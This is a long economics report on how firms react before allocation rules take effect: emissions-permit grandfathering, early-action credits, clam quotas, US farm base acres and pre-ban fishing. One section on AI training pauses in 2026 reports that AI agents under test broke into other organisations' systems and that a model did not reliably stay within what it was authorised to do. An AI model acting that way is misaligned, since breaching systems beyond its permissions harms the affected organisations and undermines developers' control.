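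The price of first-phase permits climbed above €30, then halved in April 2006 when it became clear that the cap exceeded actual emissions. By the end of 2007 the permits were almost worthless. Bogachev and Venmans (2026) trace the surplus to governments setting the caps without verified emissions data. Bad estimates can create a surplus even if no company inflated its records or raised its emissions.

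A company could also get more permits by arguing for them. Costello and Grainger cite a study by Rode (2021) of the British allocation, in which companies could appeal. It found that companies with financial ties to members of the House of Commons increased their shares, on average, relative to other companies. For a company with good political connections, an appeal may well be cheaper than running a plant at a loss.

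### Markets that keep recalculating

Under updating, a race can continue after a market opens. Neuhoff and colleagues write that most American markets for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides avoided this by allocating allowances once, at the start, with a clear understanding that they would not do so again. Europe instead negotiated its allowances one period at a time. At the April 2006 price of €11 per allowance, a year's allowances were worth about €24 billion, so companies had much to gain from guessing how the next round would work.

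The European Commission and several governments said that current behaviour would not affect later allowances. Neuhoff and colleagues doubted that governments could keep to this indefinitely. They found it hard to imagine a government deciding in 2011 to give free allowances to a power station that had closed in 2003. If a plant must stay open to keep its allowances, its current behaviour already affects what it receives later to some extent.

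They simulated the British and European electricity systems with a model that meets demand using the cheapest mix of power stations, and compared an auction with two kinds of updating. Under a uniform benchmark, every plant received 0.35 tons of allowances for each megawatt-hour it had generated in the previous period. Under a fuel-specific benchmark, gas plants received 0.35 tons and coal plants 0.75. The carbon price stayed at €20 a ton.

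The following figures, calculated for this report, show why the second design does more damage. They use the emission rates in Keats Martinez and Neuhoff's earlier paper, about 0.93 tons per megawatt-hour for coal and 0.37 for gas, and do not discount future allowances.

| Net carbon cost per megawatt-hour | Coal | Gas | Coal's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | €18.60 | €7.30 | €11.30 |
| Uniform benchmark | €11.60 | €0.30 | €11.30 |
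| Fuel-specific benchmark | €3.60 | €0.30 | €3.30 |

A uniform benchmark gives coal and gas plants the same reward for generating electricity, so it preserves the incentive to switch from coal to gas. A fuel-specific benchmark gives coal a larger reward, which cancels most of its extra carbon cost and leaves generators with much less reason to switch.

The simulations were consistent with this. In Britain, the uniform benchmark lowered electricity prices compared with an auction and barely changed emissions, whereas the fuel-specific benchmark raised emissions substantially. Neuhoff and colleagues then modelled a case in which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands adopted updating while the rest of Europe held auctions. For 2008–2012, the fuel-specific benchmark in those three countries raised European emissions by about a seventh as much as abandoning carbon control everywhere. The uniform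 benchmark raised them by less than a hundredth as much.

These results probably understate the effect of the uniform benchmark, because the model held electricity demand fixed, when cheaper electricity would lead people to use more. The model also did not cover allowances based directly on a plant's own emissions. Neuhoff and colleagues expected these to be even worse, since a plant that became more efficient would receive fewer allowances.

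They also simulated the rule that a closed plant loses its allowance. British companies retired 7.1 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2015 and 14.2 by 2022 when allowances were auctioned, but only 2.5 and 7.2 gigawatts when plants had to stay open to keep their free allowances. This had little effect on simulated emissions, although it delayed investment in cleaner plants. A company can thus respond to an allocation rule by keeping equipment it would otherwise scrap, as well as by running it harder.

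The simulated increases in emissions depend on the fixed carbon price. Under a binding cap, total emissions cannot rise, so updating raises the permit price and shifts emission cuts onto other countries or industries. Before a market opens, no cap forces others to pollute less, so a company that pollutes more to enlarge its first allowance adds to total emissions.

### What companies did once the markets were running

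Neuhoff and colleagues assume in their model that companies notice the value of future allowances and act on it. Researchers have also looked for this behavior in real emissions.

In *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, Di Maria, Anderson and Convery estimated what each EU country would have emitted in 2005–2007 without the emissions market, and compared this with its verified emissions. They found that the market reduced emissions by 107 million tons in some places and inflated them by 119 million tons, or 2 percent, in others, a net increase of 12 million tons. They attribute the inflation to over-generous allowances and possible uncertainty about how governments would allocate later ones. A company that thought its current emissions might count toward its next allocation had a reason to keep them high.

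This is weak evidence of a race. Any forecast will be too high for some countries and too low for others, so adding up the errors in each direction separately would show both a reduction and inflation even if the market had changed nothing. Such errors would produce two totals roughly as close as 107 and 119 million, though that doesn't prove they are the cause here. Colmer and colleagues go further and call it futile to evaluate emissions markets with national or sectoral totals, because too many other things affect those totals.

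In a preliminary draft, *Allocating emissions permits in cap-and-trade programs*, Fowlie (2010) comes much closer to isolating the motive. She studied electricity producers in the NOx Budget Program, a market for nitrogen oxide permits covering several American states. Every producer needed permits for its emissions, but only some could earn future permits by producing more now. The value of this reward also varied by season.

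These differences let her separate the reward from the cost. Suppose a power station emits 2 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, and each megawatt-hour also earns it 1.5 kilograms of future permits. If the company considers both and values future permits at the current price, it should respond to a higher permit price as if it emitted only half a kilogram per megawatt-hour. A company that ignored the reward would respond to the cost of the full 2 kilograms.

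Fowlie examined how producers decided whether to restart idle generating units. Among larger and more polluting producers, higher permit prices discouraged restarting, but less so where production earned future permits. She could not reject the hypothesis that these producers gave equal weight to the cost of permits and the value of the future permits they earned. Among smaller or cleaner producers, she detected no effect of either. Across all producers, she could not rule out that permit prices had no average effect on supply.

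The reward in Fowlie's study came from an existing market with rules that companies could read, so her result doesn't show that companies expand years ahead on the basis of a rumour. But a rush to beat a coming cost cannot explain the result, because all the producers already faced the cost and only the reward varied in the way her comparison required. The result also suggests that a baseline race might involve mostly the largest companies, which have the most allowances at stake and can afford staff to work out what a future permit is worth. An average over many small firms would therefore be a poor guide to how companies would behave under a rule covering only a few big ones.

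Branger and co-authors (2015) found related strategic behaviour in the European market. According to Costello and Grainger, the paper is about the minimum output that a plant needed to qualify for free allowances. The EU introduced these thresholds to stop giving too many allowances to plants that produced little, and some firms increased output to reach them. Branger and co-authors concluded that emissions would have fallen further if allowances had risen in proportion to output, with no thresholds.

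A threshold concentrates the incentive on plants just below it. Suppose a plant must produce 500,000 tons of cement to receive allowances worth €2 million. A plant that would otherwise produce 480,000 tons gains the full €2 million by producing another 20,000, so it could lose almost €100 on each extra ton and still come out ahead. A plant already producing 600,000 tons gains no more allowances by adding output. Threshold effects are therefore easier to attribute to the allowances than a general rise in output, because a boom in demand would not by itself push plants just over the threshold. But because the incentive is so concentrated, the size of the response can't be used to estimate the effect of a proportional baseline.

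According to Costello and Grainger's summary, Meng (2017) used the expectation of grandfathered carbon permits to estimate what it would cost regulated firms to reduce their emissions. This method relies on expected permits having a value before a market opens, which is also the first step in any baseline race. In the second step, firms raise their emissions to get more permits. An estimate of the cost of cutting emissions does not show whether firms did this.

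### Offsets and inflated baselines

Carbon offsets create a similar temptation outside any capped market. An offset scheme pays someone to emit less than they otherwise would have, so it needs a baseline estimate of what they would have emitted. Costello and Grainger note the common concern that firms manipulate this baseline, for instance by clearing forest faster or delaying renewable energy before a scheme begins. A landowner who normally clears 10 hectares a year could clear 15 while officials are measuring, then go back to 10 and be credited with saving 5 hectares a year. The buyer of those credits then emits more, even though the landowner is clearing as much forest as before the measurement.

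A related problem involves HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto Protocol's offset scheme for projects in developing countries, factories could earn credits by capturing and destroying HFC-23. If the credits were worth more than the cost of destroying the gas, a factory could profit by making more refrigerant than it could otherwise sell at a profit, or by running its process so that more HFC-23 formed. Refrigerant output could also rise because demand grew. A rise in HFC-23 per ton of refrigerant is stronger evidence that a factory was seeking credits, because higher sales alone give no reason for it.

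The extra HFC-23 that a factory destroys doesn't warm the climate, but the resulting credits allow somebody elsewhere to emit greenhouse gases that a cap would otherwise have prevented. The factory earns these credits while the scheme is running, so its incentive to produce excess gas has no cut-off date and lasts as long as the credits remain profitable.

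## What happens to those who hold back before the baseline?

Under grandfathering, a firm that cuts its emissions before the baseline can lose allowances, even if none of its rivals expands. Suppose four firms each emit 10 units a year, and a regulator plans to divide a capped total of allowances in proportion to emissions in a coming baseline year. If nothing changes, each firm will get 25 percent. But if one firm cuts to 5 units before then, the four will emit 35 in total, and its share will be 5/35, or 14.3 percent. The other three will get 28.6 percent each without changing their emissions.

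Making the same cut a little later would not reduce the firm's allowances. If each unit is 1,000 tons and the cap is 28 units, the firm that cut early receives 4 units of allowances and has to buy 1 more to cover its emissions. If it had waited until after the cut-off date, it would have received 7 and had 2 left to sell. Waiting is therefore worth 3,000 allowances a year. At $20 each, that comes to $300,000 over five years, or $150,000 if the firm thinks the rule has an even chance of taking effect. Suppose that installing a cleaner boiler before the baseline year instead of after it would save the firm $100,000 in fuel. The firm should install it early if no rule is in prospect, but wait if this one is.

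This early-action penalty comes from the same term in the formula as the baseline race, since each unit a firm gives up lowers its allowance by θ. But the penalty may well affect more firms than the race does, because postponing a project is easier than expanding, which costs money and may require a plant that nobody can build in time. A manager who would never run a furnace at a loss to inflate the figures might still put off replacing it. A regulator would also struggle to detect the delay, because emissions would stay the same.

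The penalty matters most for cuts that are cheap to postpone. *Closing the Gap* (Rolfe, Michaelowa and Dutschke, 1999) points out that a firm that buys polluting equipment now may later spend more complying with a cap than its extra allowances are worth.

### The dispute over early cuts in greenhouse gases

The penalty became a political issue after December 1997, when governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol. The treaty set a target for industrialised countries of average emissions in 2008–2012 about 5 percent below 1990 levels, with individual targets of 7 percent below for the United States and 6 percent below for Canada. Companies could cut emissions in the decade before these limits applied, but neither country had decided how to divide its national total among companies.

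President Clinton proposed rewarding companies that acted early in October 1997, according to *Basic Issues in Considering a Credit for Early Action Program* (1998), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. A year after the proposal, the Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Analysis of early action crediting proposals* reported that many companies feared a future programme would not recognise emissions cuts they made now. Companies that hoped for free credits had an incentive to say this, but their behaviour lends the claim some support. According to the Pew Center, an important reason companies reported their cuts to a voluntary government register was that they wanted a public record that might earn them credit later.

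In March 1999 John Chafee, a Republican senator, introduced *S. 547* (U.S. Senate, 1999), a bill to let the president sign agreements with companies that cut emissions early. It had twelve sponsors from both parties, and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 1999) praised it and urged Congress to act that year. Representative Rick Lazio introduced a stricter version in the House in July. Neither bill became law, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. But the debate over the bills produced two remedies for the early-action penalty and most of the objections to those remedies.

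### Baseline protection and early-action credits

Baseline protection means that a firm's early cuts do not lower the figure the regulator later uses to set the firm's allowance. *Early Crediting and Baseline Protection* (Rolfe 1999), a brief for a Canadian environmental law group, gives an example in which the government hands out allowances in 2005 equal to 95 percent of each firm's 2003 emissions. If a firm took steps in 1999 that reduced its emissions, officials add the reduction back to its 2003 figure before calculating the 95 percent.

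The way officials calculate the reduction matters a lot to growing firms. Under the Chafee bill, a firm earned credits for emissions below a fixed level from an earlier period, and officials would add back only those credits. Rolfe preferred a "reconstructed" baseline, an estimate of what the firm would have emitted in the baseline year without its cuts. The invented firm below emitted 100 tons in the earlier period and would have reached 130 by the baseline year by running its existing plants more.

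| Actual emissions in baseline year | Figure used with no protection | Figure used under the Chafee bill | Reconstructed figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 (no cuts) | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 110 | 110 | 110 | 130 |
| 90 | 90 | 100 | 130 |

Under the Chafee bill, this firm would still get the largest allowance by doing nothing. A cut from 130 to 110 earns no protection, because 110 is above the old level of 100. The reconstructed figure removes the penalty, but officials must estimate emissions that never occurred. Rolfe would limit the adjustment to specific projects with measurable and verifiable effects. He would also subtract any emissions that a project moves elsewhere. Otherwise, a factory that switched from oil to coal-fired electricity could keep its old figure while the power company claimed a higher one for the same energy use.

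Credit for early action gives a firm extra allowances for cuts it has already made. Under the Chafee bill, as Rolfe and his co-authors describe it, a firm would have received one ton of credit for every ton its emissions were below the old level, each year until limits took effect. A cut of one ton a year from 1991 could have earned 13 tons of credit if limits began in 2003. A firm could also use credits against a carbon tax, whereas baseline protection has no effect unless the government chooses grandfathering.

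Both remedies depend on a promise about a law that does not yet exist. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change concluded that the president had no authority to make such a promise alone, and a later Congress could ordinarily pass a law that broke it. But in *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court had recognised that the government may owe damages for changing a rule if it has signed a contract accepting the risk of that change. The Pew Center therefore saw an advantage in signed agreements authorised by statute, the approach taken in the Chafee bill.

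Rolfe and colleagues warn that government debate over who will qualify for credits can also cause delay, because firms may hold back projects until they know which ones will earn the most. They argue that a government should commit to baseline protection and clearly reject early credits, so that nobody gains by waiting for them.

### Who pays for the credits

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank that campaigns against government regulation, opposed both Kyoto and the credits. CEI's *Early Action Crediting* presents the credits as a scheme to build business support for the treaty, since they would be worthless unless the treaty or something like it took effect. It also objects on economic grounds that one company's credit has to come out of another's allowance.

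CEI imagines four companies, A to D, which emit 25 tons each in a country with a cap of 80 tons. Without credits for early cuts, each company gets 20 allowances. If the government instead sets aside 20 allowances for early cuts and divides the other 60 equally, each company starts with 15. A and B make early cuts and earn 10 credits each, which brings each of them to 25. C and D stay at 15 and must either cut more deeply than the treaty would require or buy allowances from A and B. The last two rows of this table extend the example.

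| Allowances per company | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division, no credits | 20 | 20 |
| Credits earned by A and B only | 25 | 15 |
| Credits earned equally by all four | 20 | 20 |
| Grandfathering after A and B cut to 20 tons | 17.8 | 22.2 |

Nobody seriously disputed that credits would have to come out of the national total. The Pew Center, which favoured credits, wrote as much, and CEI quotes the Center for Clean Air Policy, which wrote one of the crediting plans, to the same effect. Rolfe and colleagues call the division a zero-sum game and add that the companies left out may be the ones for which cuts are most expensive. CEI expected the losers to be small businesses without the money or expertise to take part.

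But CEI starts from an equal division, which leaves out the problem that the credits were meant to solve. If the government instead grandfathers allowances based on emissions after A and B have cut to 20 tons each, A and B get 17.8 allowances each and C and D get 22.2. C and D therefore gain from the cuts that A and B made. A small credit would only restore equal shares, but the 10 credits in CEI's example go well beyond that. The objection is a good reason to reject generous credits but gives little reason to reject baseline protection.

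CEI also complains that companies would join purely in self-defence, to avoid ending up like C and D. For anyone who wants lower emissions, that is an advantage of the scheme. If all four companies earn 5 credits, each is back at 20 allowances, just as four firms that all expand each keep a quarter of the total. But competing for credits leaves less carbon in the atmosphere than competing to expand, provided the cuts are real.

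It is very uncertain how much the other companies would have lost. The Pew Center calculated that early credits could use up between 4 and 53 percent of American allowances for 2008–2012. The high figure assumes that every emitter takes part and immediately meets the Kyoto target, which nobody expected. Two of the plans limited credits to 5 percent of the national total, but a limit makes the reward less certain. If companies can reserve credits in advance, Rolfe and colleagues expect that the first to do so will be those that were going to cut emissions anyway.

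### Cuts that would have happened anyway

If A and B would have made their cuts without a reward, crediting them takes allowances from C and D without reducing emissions any further. All credits for past action have this defect, because a reward can't change what a company has already done. Rolfe and colleagues estimated that the Chafee bill might give 3 to 12 percent of the American total to past cuts, worth $10 billion to $40 billion at $50 per ton of carbon.

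Many of those cuts were doubtful in the first place. Companies had reported them to the voluntary register, which let them choose their own baselines and certify their own figures. In the register's first two years, companies claimed cuts of about 257 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. GAO judged that many of the claims would probably fail a stricter test. GAO describes a power company that replaces one coal boiler with a gas boiler and reports the saving, but runs its three other coal plants for longer and emits more overall. Rolfe and colleagues cite an environmental group's review, which found that only 3 percent of the 100 million tons claimed by the largest utilities were net reductions.

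The House bill tried to deal with this by requiring outside verification of past cuts. It also required a notice to Congress once credits reached the equivalent of 350 million metric tons of carbon, according to a summary in the Congressional Record (1999). Verification can establish that emissions fell, but it is harder to determine whether they would have fallen anyway, and an auditor can't do that from meter readings.

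Letting companies choose their own baseline year can create too many allowances, although it seems a simpler way to protect those that cut early. The Los Angeles emissions market let each company choose a year between 1989 and 1992. Each could pick its busiest year, and those years differed between companies. Rolfe and colleagues report that allowances in the market's first year exceeded the region's peak-year emissions by 16 percent.

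The same dispute returned in 2014 over the Clean Power Plan, a proposal by the US Environmental Protection Agency to limit carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The agency had used 2012 data to set each state's target, but states would not have to comply until 2020, which raised the question of whether they should get credit for cuts made in between. EDF's *The Clean Power Plan and Early Action by States* (2014) supported recognising early action in principle, as EDF had in 1999, but warned against crediting wind or solar plants that a state's own laws already required. If a state has to cut 100 tons and receives 30 tons of credit for plants it would have built anyway, it needs only 70 tons of new cuts.

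In CEI's example, undeserved credits leave less for other companies, because the government deducts the credits from a fixed cap. Under the Clean Power Plan, nobody would have deducted them, so total emissions cuts would have been smaller. *Options for Addressing Early Action Greenhouse Gas Reductions and Offsets*, a working paper from the World Resources Institute, argues more generally that badly designed early credits inflate the cap.

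Rolfe argues that a regulator should require a firm to prove it wouldn't have made a cut anyway before giving it credits, but not before protecting its baseline. Suppose a project is barely profitable on its own. If baseline protection requires that proof, the project fails the test and the firm's allowance shrinks, so the firm has a reason to postpone the project. Protection only has to leave the firm no worse off than if it had waited, so its motive for cutting doesn't matter.

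Rolfe would also have protected only cuts made from 1999 onwards, because the purpose was to stop firms from delaying. He calculated that protecting cuts back to 1990 could cost other Canadian firms $1 billion to $3 billion, and firms that had cut in the 1980s would still have got nothing. The argument for protecting earlier cuts is about trust. American officials had told power companies they would receive "appropriate credit" for voluntary cuts, and Rolfe and colleagues concede that firms penalised for good behaviour may be less willing to repeat it.

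Despite these faults, Rolfe and colleagues thought early credits might be better than no action, because large emitters strongly opposed a tax or a binding cap. They preferred baseline protection followed by a tax or binding cap.

Governments could avoid this problem by not grandfathering. Damon, Cole and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Grandfathering* that grandfathering removes the incentive to cut back before a rule takes effect. That is a little too strong for cuts that pay for themselves quickly, such as those from installing a boiler that saves a lot of fuel. But where the parties will negotiate only if there is grandfathering, baseline protection may be the most that early movers can get. Costello and Grainger's reverse grandfathering would instead reward early movers for holding back, rather than penalize them.

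### The AI training pauses of 2026

AI developers held back some of their work in 2026 after a series of security failures. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began a two-week pause on part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

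OpenAI went further in September, pausing training of its latest models after more incidents. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

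No AI baseline exists yet, so its effect on these companies can only be inferred. Suppose the invented risk budget used that year as its baseline, with Alder, Birch and Cedar on course to use 600, 200 and 100 units of training computation. Birch finds a safety problem, stops training for about five weeks and ends the year at 180. Its allowance falls from 0.200 percentage points of risk to 0.184, while Alder's rises from 0.600 to 0.614 and Cedar's from 0.100 to 0.102. Most of what Birch loses goes to Alder, the largest developer. As with expansion, allowances would stay the same if all three changed their computation by the same proportion, so the penalty falls on a developer that pauses alone.

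The August pauses would probably have lowered the real companies' yearly training totals only slightly. Two weeks without any training would remove about 4 percent of a year's total, and OpenAI stopped only some of its training. Its chips may have been used for other work, and the run it delayed until late August could still use much of its computation before the end of the year. An open-ended pause that began in September could matter more. A developer that expected 2026 to count toward the baseline would have a reason to resume before December, though one that had just lost control of its agents might have much stronger reasons not to.

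The effect of shelving a release depends on what the regulator measures. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra, so a baseline that counted training computation would include it even if the public never used the model. A baseline that counted inference or revenue would leave out whatever the model might have added by serving customers, so a developer that withheld a finished model it considered unsafe would receive fewer allowances.

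Baseline protection would be difficult to apply here. A regulator would have to estimate how much computation OpenAI would have used without the pause, and the main evidence would be OpenAI's own plans, which it would have an incentive to overstate. Credits for pausing raise a further problem, because these companies paused after their own systems had failed. The extra allowance would reduce the shares of other developers, including any whose systems had never given them reason to pause. Rolfe's distinction suggests a more defensible rule: the regulator would restore the computation that a developer can show it gave up, but no more.

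A government could promise this before deciding whether to cap AI risk. Rolfe and colleagues made the same point about carbon. A government needs detailed rules for reconstructing baselines only if it later chooses grandfathering. The promise would be most useful to a developer still deciding whether to pause. The case for protecting pauses already made in 2026 would rest on fairness and on what developers would expect next time.

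## Do people rush before other rules that count or restrict past use?

The evidence from emissions markets that people expand to win larger allowances is only patchy. There are more cases in fishing, farming and land settlement, and in a few of them researchers could compare people who expected a rule with similar people who did not. Across these cases, some people wanted a bigger record of past activity, while others wanted to finish before a ban or claim something before anyone else did.

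### Boats sent out to build a catch record

Many governments manage fisheries with individual transferable quotas, which give each participant a tradable share of the permitted catch. Governments usually base these shares on past catches, so a boat owner who expects quotas has much the same reason to expand as a factory owner who expects grandfathered permits.

In *A Tale of Two Clams*, Brandt (2003) compared two fisheries off the U.S. mid-Atlantic coast, one for surf clams and the other for ocean quahogs, another kind of clam. Both came under quotas in 1990, but while officials and the industry were negotiating from 1985 to 1989, most people expected quotas only for surf clams. The quahog fishery therefore gives a rough idea of what would have happened to surf clams if nobody had expected quotas.

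Surf clammers knew from the start that the quotas would be free, would depend in some way on past catches, and would each attach to a boat. Regulators had stopped issuing new licences in 1979, but some owners had idle licensed boats that they could send out to earn a catch record. The median number of active boats rose 16 percent, from 119 in 1980–1984 to 138 in 1985–1989. It fell to 56 after 1990, when owners could sell a quota separately from its boat.

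An annual limit already capped the total surf clam catch, so adding boats mostly spread the same catch across more of them. Brandt tested whether this lowered productivity, meaning the harvest from a given amount of boats, gear, fuel and labour.

| Change in average productivity | As negotiations began (early to late 1980s) | As quotas began (late 1980s to early 1990s) | Whole period (early 1980s to early 1990s) |
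|---|---|---|---|
| Surf clams | −5.5% | +8.9% | +2.8% |
| Ocean quahogs | −1.2% | +3.7% | +2.4% |

Over the whole period, the two fisheries improved by about the same amount. Someone who compared only the years just before and just after 1990 would attribute a gain of 8.9 percent to the quotas, but Brandt argues that much of this gain came from owners retiring boats they had brought back to build up their record.

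The productivity figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a fall of 0.06 between two five-year averages could easily be chance. Surf clam productivity averaged 1.07 on Brandt's index in the early 1980s, with a year-to-year standard deviation of 0.18.

A baseline race is a good explanation for the returning boats, but shorter fishing hours may account for some of them. Regulators cut the time each boat could spend harvesting surf clams by 88 percent between 1983 and 1986. An owner whose boat could fish for only a few hours had a reason to send out a second one, whether or not quotas were coming. Brandt reports these cuts only for surf clams, so the comparison with quahogs may not remove the effect of the cuts. The same boats could also switch between the two clams with little change of gear, so a race in one fishery could affect the other.

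Other fisheries may have had no such race. A witness before Canada's parliamentary fisheries committee, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, could not recall owners investing in bigger boats to win a larger quota, and thought it would have been "pretty risky". But this is only one person's memory, and a race for quotas would have been hard to notice because fishers were already racing each other for fish in very short seasons. According to the same testimony, the last open seasons on Canada's west coast lasted nine days for black cod and fourteen for halibut. The point about risk is still plausible, and it fits the clam case, where owners already had the boats they needed.

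### Crops planted for a future subsidy

American farmers had a similar incentive in the years before 2002. Under a 1996 law, the government paid them according to their "base acres", the average area they had planted with each subsidised crop in 1991–1995, regardless of what they planted later. In 2002 Congress let them replace the old base with their average for 1998–2001. A farmer who expected this could have planted more of the crops with the highest payments, such as cotton and rice, and collected larger subsidies for years afterwards.

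Khandelwal (2005), in *Are U.S. Agricultural Subsidies Amber or Green?*, used government farm surveys to test whether farmers did this. He found that they did anticipate the change, especially in 2001, but that their anticipation increased cotton and rice acreage by only 1.4 to 2.3 percent. His model implied that farmers in 2001 saw a 42 percent chance of an update. He calculated that the increase would have been 3.5 to 5.8 percent if they had been certain of it.

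Khandelwal notes that the 42 percent matches an official estimate that 40 percent of farmers updated their base. The match is limited support for the figure, because the share of farmers who used the option shows how many found it worthwhile, which may be unrelated to how likely they had thought it was that the option would be offered.

Hendricks and Sumner's *The Effects of Policy Expectations on Crop Supply* helps explain why the response was so small. They simulated corn and soybean planting in Iowa, Illinois and Indiana by farmers who see a 50 percent chance that each new farm law will update the base. Because the government averages four years of planting, an extra acre of corn in one year adds only a quarter of an acre to the base. In their low-price case, where subsidies are higher, the expected future payments from that extra acre have a present value of about $59. The corn from the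 acre sells for about $674, so the incentive is similar to a 9 percent rise in the price of corn.

But the extra corn usually goes on land that would have grown soybeans, which earn base acres too. Allowing for the soybean payments given up, the incentive to plant corn shrinks to the equivalent of a 5 percent price rise. If a 10 percent price rise leads farmers to plant 3 percent more corn, as Hendricks and Sumner assume, the prospect of an update adds 1.5 percent to corn acreage. Soybean acreage falls by 1.8 percent. An analyst who ignored soybeans would overestimate the effect on corn by 72 percent.

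Most of the other studies that Hendricks and Sumner review also found modest effects. In a survey by Coble, Miller and Hudson (2008), about 4 percent of Iowa farmers and 15.7 percent of Mississippi cotton farmers said they had changed their planting in anticipation of an update. In an experiment by McIntosh, Shogren and Dohlman (2007), participants divided tokens between a subsidised crop and an unsubsidised one. The possibility of an update had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because participants also faced a chance that the programme would end. The highest estimate, an increase of up to 6.25 percent in corn acreage, came from a simulation by Bhaskar and Beghin (2010) that left out the subsidies on competing crops.

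Farmers do not seem to have raced before the original 1996 law. Khandelwal explains that Republicans unexpectedly won control of Congress in November 1994 and circulated the plan for a fixed base in June 1995. By then most farmers had finished or nearly finished planting for 1995, the last year that counted toward the base. The 2002 update may have made a later surprise harder, since farmers had learned that the base could change.

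### A Dutch herd that grew for another reason

The growth of the Dutch dairy herd can look like a race to build up a baseline. In 2015 the government decided to limit the phosphate in cow manure, which pollutes water. It later agreed to give each farm tradable phosphate rights based on the number of cows the farm had in July 2015. The national herd had been growing before then. Statistics Netherlands' *Number of pigs stable, but more dairy cows* (2015) reported that the number of calves and yearlings kept for breeding rose by 7 percent in the year to December 2014, while the number of dairy cows and calves rose by nearly 1 percent.

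However, Statistics Netherlands attributes the growth to farmers preparing to sell more milk once the European Union abolished its milk production quotas on 1 April 2015.

The dates also make a race seem unlikely. Dutch Dairy Association's *Short term implementation laws on phosphates inevitable* gives the reference date as 2 July 2015. NL Times' *Dairy cattle limited to protect environment* (2015) reported the decision to limit phosphate one day later, so a farmer who first heard of it there could no longer add cows in time. De Snoo's *EZ maintains phosphate reduction plan* (2017) reports that the number of dairy cows rose again in 2016, when an extra cow no longer earned any rights.

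Some farmers may have guessed earlier that a limit was coming, because the sector already had a phosphate ceiling and risked exceeding it. Part of the 2016 increase may also have come from calves that farmers had kept before the reference date, since a heifer takes about two years to start giving milk, but neither possibility is evidence of a race.

The rule still rewarded expansion, even if few farmers had expanded for that reason. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch dairy farmers must reduce herds to meet phosphate rules* (2016) reported that as many as 100,000 cows might have to go across all farms. A farm that had enlarged its herd for the new milk market would start those cuts with more rights than a neighbour that had planned to expand a year later.

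### Fishing and building before a ban

The Phoenix Islands Protected Area is a stretch of the central Pacific about the size of California, controlled by the island nation of Kiribati, which closed it to all commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. The earliest online mention of a possible full closure that researchers found dates from September 2013, so fishing companies had about sixteen months to respond.

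McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, used satellite tracking to estimate how many hours boats spent fishing each day in the future reserve from 2012 to 2016. They compared it with the waters around Kiribati's other two island chains, the Line and Gilbert Islands, where boats pursue mostly the same tuna and no closure was planned. Until August 2013, fishing in the two regions followed nearly the same trend. After that, it rose in the future reserve and stayed roughly level in the comparison waters. They estimate that the prospect of closure increased fishing by 130 percent. The first year and a half of the ban would only make up for this extra fishing.

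This result is surprising for an open fishery. If anyone can fish, boats should keep arriving until there is no profit left, so nobody has a reason to fish more when a closure is announced. McDermott and colleagues suggest that some profit remained because Kiribati limited access and because certain fleets knew these waters better than their rivals. Fleets expanded roughly in proportion to their earlier presence, which fits that explanation.

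Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, reject the whole interpretation. They attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that changes where tuna gather. They point out that fishing also surged in other countries' waters and on the high seas, where boats had no closure to rush ahead of.

McDermott and colleagues adjusted for sea surface temperature in each region, which made no difference to their estimate. The gap between the regions also opened in late 2013, well before El Niño peaked at the end of 2015. But the comparison region could hide a shift in fishing, because it combines the Gilbert Islands, west of the reserve, with the Line Islands to the east. If tuna moved eastward, fishing could have fallen in one chain and risen in the other, leaving the total flat while boats converged on the waters between them. The early timing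 makes some anticipation likely, but the 130 percent may include boats that were following the fish.

Landowners have also rushed to act before restrictions under the US Endangered Species Act, which can limit what they do with land where a protected species lives. McDermott and colleagues mention owners in North Carolina who cut down trees before red-cockaded woodpeckers could settle in them. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) studied land around Tucson, Arizona, where the protection of a small owl threatened to limit building. It found that development of the owl's habitat sped up after events likely to alarm the owners, and its preferred estimate is that owners built about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Even a year can matter, because a building put up just before a restriction takes effect may be one that the restriction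 would have prevented.

### Races to claim land and keep a battleship

Nash points out that when a resource goes to whoever claims it first, the race leads people to spend too much effort on winning and to take the resource too early. Settlement of the American West is the standard example. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could get 160 acres of public land almost free by living on it and farming it for five years.

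*The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) argues that this rule used up much of the land's value. For example, a plot might lose its farmer $100 a year until a railway arrives in 1890, and be worth $800 after that. The best time to start farming is 1890. But a settler who waits until then will find somebody else there, so settlers have a reason to arrive in 1889, or in 1888 to beat those who would come in 1889. If enough equally capable settlers are competing, somebody will arrive in 1882 and lose $800 by 1890 to gain land worth $800. By contrast, the four firms that shared a fixed total of allowances in the earlier example wasted only 14 percent of the allowances' value, because each firm could get a larger share without taking everything.

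In 1991, Douglas Allen disputed the conclusion that homesteading was simply wasteful. He argued that the government wanted settlers on the land early because they helped it hold territory that Native Americans and others contested. In later work with Bryan Leonard, he argues that homesteading in the early twentieth century helped make the seizure of Native land permanent. On this view, settling early served the government's purpose but badly harmed the people whom the settlers displaced.

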